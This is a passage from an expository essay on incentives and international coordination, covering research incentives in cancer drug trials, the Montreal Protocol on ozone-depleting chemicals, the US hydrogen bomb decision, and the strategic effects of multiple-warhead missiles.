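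[(*μ*₁/*μ*₂) × (1 + *μ*₂)/(1 + *μ*₁) × (1 − *τ*₂)/(1 − *τ*₁)]^*k*,

where *μ* is the markup over the cost of production, *τ* is the external cost, and *k* measures how strongly research responds to incentives. Acemoglu estimates markups of 46 per cent for companies that specialise in prevention and 170 per cent for those that specialise in cures. With external costs left out, the expression in brackets is about 0.5. Since *k* is about 1.2, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is a little under half the market's.

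Acemoglu's other examples are energy and automation. In the car industry, the best ratio of fossil-fuel to clean technology is between 44 and 57 per cent of the market ratio, counting only climate damage to the United States. The external cost in that calculation is only 13 per cent, but *k* is large, partly because past research in a field makes further research there easier. For automation, the best ratio is about 18 per cent below the market's, because employers ignore part of what workers lose when machines replace them.

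Acemoglu urges "ample caution" about all these figures. The health estimate is especially uncertain. The markups come from company accounts, and *k* comes from comparing research on different diseases, because there were no detailed data on prevention and cure. Acemoglu still thinks that private firms are better than governments at experimenting, and he proposes correcting their incentives without choosing technologies for them.

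### Harder science, public money and real need

The blood-cancer comparison is weak evidence about prevention, because it compares treatments for people who already have cancer. Prevention trials need large numbers of healthy volunteers, many of whom would never have become ill, so even mild side effects can be unacceptable. *Molecular cancer prevention* describes these difficulties, as well as the expense that makes such trials unattractive to companies. The recruitment and safety difficulties must account for some of the gap between 500 prevention trials and 17,000 trials for returning cancers, and Budish and his co-authors have only the histories of six drugs to counter this explanation.

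Public money fills part of the gap, but public funders also ran fewer trials for patients with better prospects. The registry probably overstates public funders' share of trials. About three-quarters of its trials with a known sponsor had public funding, whereas *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that industry funded 75 per cent of the randomised trials in those cancers.

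The statistician Barker argues in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* that the registry is a skewed subset of all cancer trials and that nobody should base policy on it. This is a fair concern about the totals, but Barker did not sort trials by type of cancer and so could not test whether the link with survival disappears in better data. The link also appears among FDA-approved drugs, which don't depend on the registry. In Barker's own sample of industry trials, only 2.3 per cent were for prevention.

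Market size often tracks need, since treatments for a disease that affects more people have more customers. Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients and the years of life lost to each cancer, and the pattern remained. Need and market size diverge across countries. Acemoglu cites evidence that medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones.

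A later paper, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, found that company trials in the least developed countries concentrated on breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer. It argued that this contradicts the earlier study, because three of the four have high survival rates. But these cancers are very common, and a company can test a drug for late-stage disease on patients with any of them. The review of lung, gastrointestinal and breast cancer fits the original finding better, because two-thirds of its trials were in palliative care, where doctors are no longer trying to cure the disease. But only a third of its trials used overall survival as their main measure, so the link between survival and trial length may be weaker now than it was before 2011.

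### Changing which research pays

One remedy is to start a drug's patent term when the drug goes on sale. That would help only if patents are the main problem, and the cancer study can't separate their effect from that of impatient managers. Bertolotti (2022) describes the evidence that stronger patents increase innovation in general as inconsistent. Longer patents also give makers of copies more reason to challenge them in court. VATT's *Longer patent durations are inefficient in promoting new drug development* summarises a study that favours other kinds of protection for this reason.

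Surrogates would help whichever cause matters more, but only if they predict survival. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because of its effect on a surrogate, then withdrew the approval after further trials showed that the drug did not help patients live longer. The same surrogate predicts survival better in some other cancers, so researchers have to test it separately for each disease.

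A company that paid for this testing would help its rivals as much as itself. For heart disease, the US government instead funded the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risk factors. After further trials, the FDA accepted both as surrogates, so companies could get most new heart drugs approved without waiting to count heart attacks and deaths.

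## Ozone-destroying chemicals: how a treaty changed what paid

Although one government could make heart-drug research profitable by funding a single long study, protecting the ozone layer required almost every government in the world to act, because a refrigerant does the same damage wherever it leaks.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals most responsible for destroying ozone, began as a safety improvement. Household refrigerators in the 1920s used sulphur dioxide, ammonia or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, the last two can burn, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 a General Motors team under Thomas Midgley, who had earlier developed leaded petrol, found that a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine worked well as a refrigerant and was neither flammable nor very toxic. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Anyone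 judging CFCs on what chemists knew then would probably have approved of them. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronics.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Ozone Secretariat, a United Nations office, lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the risks of a thinner ozone layer.

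CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. This makes them safe to handle, but it also means they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is unchanged after destroying an ozone molecule, so it can destroy thousands more before another reaction removes it. The loss is worst over Antarctica. According to NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, clouds form in that air, and the cloud particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone.

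The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Companies were then making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main types each year. The evidence was theoretical until 1985, when British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted.

### Why stopping alone achieved little

A chemical company that stopped making CFCs would have lost its customers to other producers, and the ozone layer would have been hardly any better off. Most countries were in a similar position. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) summarises a model by the economist Scott Barrett in which each of *N* countries can pay a cost of 1 to give every country, itself included, a benefit of *b*. If

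*bN* > 1 > *b*,

everyone gains if all of them pay, but each does better by not paying. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

The United States was an exception. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. That was fairly easy because other propellants were cheap, and some companies had switched before the ban. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by 1987 world CFC output was back to about its 1974 level.

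### What the Montreal Protocol changed

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Members first had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by half from 1998. They tightened the schedule as the science and the substitutes improved, and richer countries had to stop almost all production by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

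Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty was exempt if it showed that it was making the same cuts. In 1990 members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching in poorer countries. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, a little over half of it new money.

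Barrett argues that the trade limits turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in this case an assurance game. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 3 and benefits each of the ten, itself included, by 1. With trade limits, a member loses trade worth 0.5 for each outsider, and an outsider loses the same for each member. The table shows one country's payoff, depending on how many of the other nine have joined.

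| Others that have joined | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, trade limits | Join, trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | −2 | 0 | −6.5 |
| **6** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **7** | 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| **9** | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 7 |

Without trade limits, a country always does better by 2 if it stays out, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0. With trade limits, a country should join once seven others have. Both universal membership and no membership are then stable, but the first country to join does very badly. The negotiators therefore agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

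The fund is for poorer countries that would otherwise do better by staying out. If phasing out CFCs costs such a country 6 instead of 3, it gets 4 by joining and 4.5 by staying out when everyone else has joined. The other countries can pay half its cost and still gain, because its phase-out is worth 9 to them in total, before counting the trade they regain.

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credits much of the protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. This is hard to test, because members rarely have to carry out a trade threat that works. One suggestive case is South Korea, which had considered expanding its own CFC industry but joined in 1992 as the trade limits made staying out less attractive. Membership is now universal, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no state has used the treaty's exit clause.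 But the American estimates suggest that some large countries would have made cuts without any threat, so the trade limits probably mattered most for countries that expected smaller benefits or hoped to take over the CFC business.

The method is also hard to copy. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit such as a stable climate creates, at best, a coordination game, so countries can still get stuck in a bad outcome. The threat to restrict trade must also be believable. Members of the ozone treaty had a selfish reason to carry out theirs, because the limits kept CFC production from moving abroad and undercutting their own companies. Almost every product takes energy to make, so a similar ban for carbon dioxide would disrupt far more trade. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative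 of enforcement*, doubts that strong trade limits would be credible or legitimate for climate, and recommends splitting the problem into separate agreements.

### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and resisted controls on them for years. In 1975 it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. It also looked for substitutes but shelved most of this work around 1980, when further American regulation started to look unlikely. The promising candidates would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal.

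In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that it saw a commercial opportunity. Many companies could make CFCs, so profits were modest, while only a few had the expertise to develop substitutes. A limit would make CFCs scarcer and create a market for the substitutes. DuPont also preferred a treaty to rules that applied only in the United States, which would have left its European rivals free to keep selling CFCs.

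In early March 1988, six months after governments had agreed the treaty, DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. They brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, which must have made the decision easier. But its commercial interests had hardly changed in three weeks, so the new evidence, or the embarrassment of ignoring it after the 1975 promise, seems to have mattered as well as profit.

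People still disagree about whether substitutes made the treaty possible or resulted from it. Some European officials suspected in the 1980s that American companies already had substitutes and wanted a treaty to help sell them. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much more weight to the treaty, which pushed companies to look for alternatives and brought their engineers together to assess what was feasible.

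The timing mostly supports Parson's account. Commercial production of the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners began only around 1990. Electronics companies had thought CFCs were essential for cleaning circuit boards, but many soon switched to water-based cleaners or to processes that needed no cleaning, and some saved money. Still, chemists had known about several possible replacements since the 1970s. A government signing in 1987 could be fairly confident that it could halve its use of CFCs, and governments would have found it much harder to agree on cuts if there had been no possible replacements.

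The two can also reinforce each other. Barrett (2022) models countries choosing between an old technology and a new one. If the new technology becomes attractive enough as more countries use it, the choice is a coordination game even without trade limits. Going first is still risky, since switching can be very costly when few others do.

Many companies turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as substitutes. HFCs contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs are too, so the switch was probably still good for the climate. The treaty had given companies a financial reason to avoid damaging ozone, but not the climate. Governments corrected this in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which cuts HFCs in stages. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

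### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

Countries report their own CFC production, but the atmosphere provides an independent check. CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam, survives for about 52 years on average. If *B* is the total amount in the air, then

emissions = change in *B* per year + *B*/52.

Suppose the air contains 5.2 million tonnes of an ozone-destroying chemical. Natural processes destroy about 100,000 tonnes a year, so if the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 70,000 tonnes.

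Some emissions are legal and expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades. These emissions should decline over time, but in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues announced that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* describes how hard it is to estimate how much could still come from old equipment, though slow leaks don't easily explain a sudden rise.

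Researchers found much of the source by combining measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. Air arriving from eastern China carried more CFC-11 than before, and the models traced the increase mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts eastern China's share of the global increase at around 60 per cent. It also reports high emissions there of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11, which suggests new production as well as use. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives, so companies that obeyed the law had to compete with rivals who had lower costs.

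The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Exposure and domestic enforcement were enough without any country imposing a trade ban on China, perhaps because the trade was worth little to China compared with its reputation.

Verification succeeded here, but slowly. The announcement came six years after the rise began, and a company that expects six years of profit before anyone notices has a good reason to cheat. Scientists also could not locate the rest of the increase with confidence, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations nearby. At their November 2026 meeting, members failed to agree on arrangements for new stations or on measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*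 (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the world is losing its ability to track long-term recovery.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. The next full assessment will appear at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

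The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, and WMO (2026) found that its peak ozone deficit was over 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. But the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

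The ozone layer could recover later than the 2022 dates because the treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, which they turn into other products. The negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade. The exemption also makes cheating harder to detect, since scientists have to estimate the permitted leaks before they can identify illegal ones.

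### Why this problem was easier than most

A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in 1987, so governments knew whom to regulate, and those companies could hope to sell the replacements. As the treaty succeeded, the large producers stopped making CFCs, and the remaining violators were small businesses that were harder to find.

The costs were also modest, partly because the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Nobody had to give up cooling. The harm was unusually easy to measure because instruments could track both the chemicals and the loss of ozone, and the Antarctic hole appeared while the people who had to decide were still in office. Rich countries expected to suffer many of the skin cancers and could afford to act first. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) finds that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation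 depends heavily on the problem and can range from fewer than three to 200.

Armed forces used some of these chemicals. Halons, which contain bromine, put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and American military standards called for a CFC to clean circuit boards. But the armed forces could find other cleaners and keep stocks of halon for the most important uses. Giving up CFCs did not make a country easier to invade, so its generals had little reason to oppose the treaty. Even if a country took six years to discover that a rival had cheated, the delay would not put the country's survival at risk.

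## The hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads: weapons built because a rival might

Giving up a weapon is riskier for a government than giving up a refrigerant, because a rival that cheats may be able to threaten it before it can respond. In 1949 American leaders had to decide whether that risk justified building the hydrogen bomb, which their scientific advisers hoped nobody would build.

### What the advisers recommended

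The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 without announcing it. The United States had only just set up a system for detecting distant tests (Holloway, 1996), and President Truman announced the explosion three weeks later. The physicist Herbert York (1975) points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years. It took four years and six weeks, but the timing still came as a shock because most officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it.

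Several scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, so the bomb's makers can keep adding more to get a bigger explosion. Physicists had studied the idea since 1942 without finding a design that worked.

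The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. None of the eight wanted to make that effort, but they did want more atomic bombs, atomic weapons for the battlefield, and research on using a little fusion to boost atomic explosions.

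Truman's advisers disagreed about whether a decision not to build the hydrogen bomb should depend on what other countries did. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the United States should never produce a hydrogen bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

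### The case for building it

The five commissioners were divided too. In a memorandum to Truman, the chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues opposed the bomb (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Two weeks later, Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) recommended starting work on the bomb at the highest priority, subject to advice from the Defense and State Departments. He thought it unwise to renounce any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not.

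Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, accused the advisers of contradicting themselves. They claimed that the Super was uniquely terrible, but also that atomic bombs would be adequate retaliation against a country that used it. He calculated that one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would destroy as large an area as about 143 atomic bombs.

The size of the targets mostly resolves the contradiction. McMahon acknowledged that Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110. At his own rate of 7 square miles per atomic bomb, about 17 would have covered Moscow, and most of a Super's extra area would have been wasted. He replied that a Super could also destroy fleets, armies and groups of airfields. More importantly, he conceded that America's crowded cities were "made-to-order" for such an explosive. The Super was probably more useful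 against the United States than to it, so Americans had good reason to prefer that neither side had one, but also reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would agree.

Their predictions about the Soviet Union differed less than their recommendations.

| Who | Soviet progress | Effect of American restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **General Advisory Committee, majority** | "By no means certain" to produce one within a decade | Building the bomb would not deter a Soviet one; refusing might set an example |
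| **Fermi and Rabi** | No date | Other countries might join a pledge, and the United States could probably detect a test that broke it |
| **The five commissioners' shared premises** | Could probably develop one in about the time America needed, which was at least three years | They disagreed |
| **Strauss** | Might already be well along | The Kremlin would not believe it |
| **McMahon** | Might have one in three years, two, or less | It would let the Soviet Union get there first |
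| **Joint Chiefs of Staff** | Might be capable of building one | It would not stop others |

On 31 January 1950, Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Formally, the Commission was to find out whether the bomb was feasible. According to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the officials who recommended this step wondered whether it would prejudge the larger decision. It was almost bound to, because the advisers had already explained that the only way to be sure a design worked was to build one and set it off.

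Six weeks later Truman ordered an all-out programme. By then British authorities had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and passed its secrets to Moscow. In an article reissued by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Hirsch and Mathews say they think the case definitely influenced this second order.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was older than Truman's order of January 1950, although what Soviet leaders did after the order seems to support the advisers' fear that the United States would start a race. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the Russian physicist German Goncharov, describes how Fuchs handed over a detailed account of American ideas in March 1948. Stalin had a translation by late April, and on 10 June the government ordered its bomb designers to work out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible.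 Goncharov's *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996) reports that Soviet leaders discussed their own hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's order and passed a resolution to build it on 26 February.

The American and Soviet governments each hurried partly because they overestimated the other's progress. The American work was a low-priority study of a design that turned out to be a dead end, but Stalin and his colleagues took the documents as evidence that the United States might be close to a major advance. In November 1949 McMahon warned that Stalin might have a hydrogen bomb within two years; Soviet physicists were then six years from a full-scale test.

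| Date | Country | Test | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 1952** | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb | 10 megatons |
| **November 1952** | United States | King, a very large atomic bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| **August 1953** | Soviet Union | Joe 4, which used some fusion | A few hundred kilotons |
| **March 1954** | United States | Bravo, which engineers could easily adapt for aircraft | 15 megatons |
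| **November 1955** | Soviet Union | First true hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

(A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is a thousandth of that.)

The Soviet Union was about three years behind the United States in developing a true hydrogen bomb. People often put the gap at only nine or ten months by comparing the American Mike test with the Soviet Joe 4 test. *Sakharov's H-bomb (1990)* rejects this comparison because the two devices worked differently. Joe 4 could not be scaled up indefinitely and was probably less powerful than King.

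The Soviet Union needed six years from the autumn of 1949, much longer than McMahon feared but well within the decade that the advisers had doubted would be enough. The Joint Chiefs were probably right that American restraint alone would not have stopped the Soviet programme, since it had begun before Truman made his decision.

### Could the United States have waited?

York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have developed a hydrogen bomb anyway. The United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs, so it would still have tested King by November 1952, and Joe 4 would only have let the Soviet Union catch up.

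Detecting Joe 4 would then have set off an American crash programme. If that programme had moved as fast as the real one, the United States would have tested a device like Mike by April 1956. York thought the test could have happened as early as September 1955, because computers had improved and scientists would have learned from their experiments on boosting.

In what York called the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have tested its hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it did, and neither side would have led by more than a few months. He argued that such a lead would have mattered little, because it takes several years to turn a successful test into a useful number of weapons, and the United States could produce them faster. York thought it more probable that the Soviet test would have slipped to 1957 or 1958. Soviet scientists had learned from Mike that a much better design existed,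 and they may have found clues in its fallout about how that design worked.

The later date now looks less certain. York wrote before Russia opened its archives, and Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, concludes that Soviet physicists found the successful design independently, after abandoning a design based on Fuchs's information at the end of 1953. If they learned little from Mike's fallout, the worst plausible case may have been the most likely. But York's argument holds even in that case, because the United States had roughly 1,200 nuclear weapons in 1953, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and a few months' delay in testing a bigger one would not have left it defenceless.

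York also saw some chance of a much better result. A delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance of this outcome well below half but thought the benefit would have been worth a small risk.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet bomb and who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, had little hope of this kind. In a 1989 passage that Gorelik quotes, he wrote that Stalin and his police chief, Beria, already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up. They would have seen American restraint either as a trick, which they would have refused to fall for, or as "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness", which they would have exploited.

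Sakharov worked on the programme, but as a junior scientist, and he was giving his own judgement forty years later, not reporting what Stalin said. The order of June 1948 supports him. His argument is strong against Fermi and Rabi, who hoped that Moscow might join a pledge, but much weaker against York, who already assumed that the Soviet Union would carry on. Sakharov and York could both be right, in which case American restraint would have achieved little and risked little.

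The remaining disagreement is about how bad it would have been to come second, which the payoff tables represent as the score for restraining alone. The Joint Chiefs thought it would be unbearable, while the advisers thought a large stock of atomic bombs would make it tolerable. York is more convincing on the military question. The political danger is harder to rule out, because allies might have lost confidence in the United States even if it could still destroy every Soviet city. Dean made this point in 1949, and the alarm over Sputnik eight years later showed how much a Soviet first could frighten Americans.

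Before it tested Mike, the United States could also have proposed that both countries agree not to test hydrogen bombs, a course between trusting Stalin and racing him, but it never did. The advisers had said that nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without a full-scale test, and Fermi and Rabi thought that such a test would be detectable. McMahon agreed that the blast would be detectable, but he had heard that instruments could not identify fusion from a distance. That was wrong, since York reports that the United States knew immediately that Joe 4 was partly a fusion bomb. The two countries could therefore have checked on each other without sending inspectors. Stalin might well have refused, or signed and cheated, but the United States would have found out before he had a proven weapon.

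### Enthusiasts at home

Some of the pressure on Truman had little to do with the Soviet Union. The Commission told him that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". Truman complained about being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. McMahon argued that without the hydrogen bomb, he did not know what the Los Alamos weapons laboratory would do after a few years.

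The physics was attractive too. In 1951 Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, and Stanislaw Ulam thought of a design that worked, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting. He later said the design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue with it. Sakharov also found the subject fascinating, but in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* he says that this was not his main motive and that he had an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable".

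The timing helps to separate these causes. Teller had promoted the bomb since the early 1940s, and for most of that time the government had given it low priority. According to McMahon, the Commission planned to have one by about 1958. Teller was no more enthusiastic in September 1949 than in July, but the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in between. Rivalry therefore seems to explain the hurry. It explains less well why the response included this weapon, when the advisers had offered a long list of other ways to make the United States stronger. Lobbying by the bomb's supporters probably mattered a good deal in that choice.

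### Why several warheads reward striking first

By the mid-1960s both countries could deliver hydrogen bombs by missile. Each missile could hit only one target until American engineers developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. The main rockets lift a small powered stage, known as the bus, into space with several warheads on board. The bus points itself at one target and releases a warhead, then adjusts its course and releases the next. The warheads can hit targets hundreds of kilometres apart.

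Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, each in its own underground silo, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it and the missile inside. The table shows the average result if one country attacks first.

| Warheads per missile | Warheads aimed at each silo | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's warheads left | Victim's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
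| **1** | 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| **3** | 1 | 334 | 800 | 1,998 | 600 |
| **3** | 2 | 667 | 960 | 999 | 120 |

With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all 1,000 of its missiles destroys 800 of its rival's. It then has none left, while the rival has 200. A smaller attack doesn't help, because each missile fired destroys only 0.8 of a missile on average.

With three warheads per missile, each missile fired can destroy 2.4. The attacker can aim one warhead at every silo and keep two-thirds of its force. If it aims two at each silo, the chance that a silo survives both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so the victim has only 40 missiles left. In general, a missile with *m* warheads, each with a probability *p* of destroying a silo, destroys more missiles than it uses up if

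*mp* > 1.

Each country now has 3,000 warheads instead of 1,000, so the balance before the war has not changed. But whoever fires first gets a large advantage, and both governments know it. The result is a severe form of the security dilemma, in which a government that would never attack an unarmed neighbour might fire in a crisis because it thinks its rival is about to.

The example leaves out both countries' bombers and their submarines, which were very hard to find. It also ignores that a government that saw an attack coming could launch its missiles before they were hit. The attacker could not be sure that *p* was 0.8, because nobody had rehearsed such an attack, and a systematic fault could make thousands of warheads miss together. In the last row, the victim's 120 remaining warheads could still destroy the attacker's largest cities. MIRVs therefore made a first strike look less bad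 compared with waiting, though still not a good idea.

### Why the United States deployed them

American officials mainly justified MIRVs as a way to get past missile defences. If each missile released several warheads, the defenders would run out of interceptors. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and some intelligence analysts mistook an air-defence network further north-west for another missile defence system.

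MIRVs also suited almost everyone at home. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had limited the Air Force to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, fewer than it wanted, and MIRVs let it cover more targets without buying more missiles. The Navy got a new submarine missile, Poseidon, that could carry ten or more warheads. Engineers already knew how to release several satellites from one rocket, so MIRVs were a fairly natural next step.

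The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968 and began talks with the Soviet Union on limiting strategic weapons in November 1969. In April 1970 each side proposed a MIRV ban that favored itself. The Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. Because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, this would have preserved the American lead. The Soviet government, which also objected to the inspections, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. That would have let it catch up, and the Americans had no good way to check whether a factory was making MIRVs.

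Satellite images showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads were inside each missile. Flight tests were much easier to observe, so the best time for a ban was before either side had finished testing. In June 1970, while the talks were still going on, the United States put its first MIRVed Minuteman missiles into service. The agreement that the two countries signed in 1972 limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, so adding warheads became the obvious way to keep competing.

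The same negotiations produced a treaty that restricted missile defences to a few sites. This removed most of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them until 550 Minuteman missiles had three warheads each. Officials could still argue that the treaty might collapse, or that they had more targets to cover. Even so, domestic supporters probably had a lot to do with the continued deployment. Domestic interests seem to explain more about MIRVs than about the hydrogen bomb, which the United States developed while the Soviet Union was working on its own.

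### The Soviet reply, and second thoughts

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them from the middle of the decade, ending an American advantage that had lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 of its heaviest type, the SS-18, with up to ten warheads each, or about 3,080 warheads in total. That was nearly three for every American silo, and by the late 1970s many American strategists worried about a Soviet first strike.

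Henry Kissinger, who had helped shape the American position in the talks as national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, another former national security adviser, recommended a small missile with a single warhead. An enemy would have to use at least one warhead to destroy that one (the first row of the table).

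In 1993 Russia and the United States signed START II, which would have removed multiple warheads from all their land-based missiles, but it never took effect. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the treaty on missile defences. The United States still reduced its own land-based missiles to one warhead each, finishing in 2014, but it kept several warheads on each submarine missile. Russia kept land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

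New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each country could choose how to distribute its warheads, and inspectors could visit bases to count how many a missile carried. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

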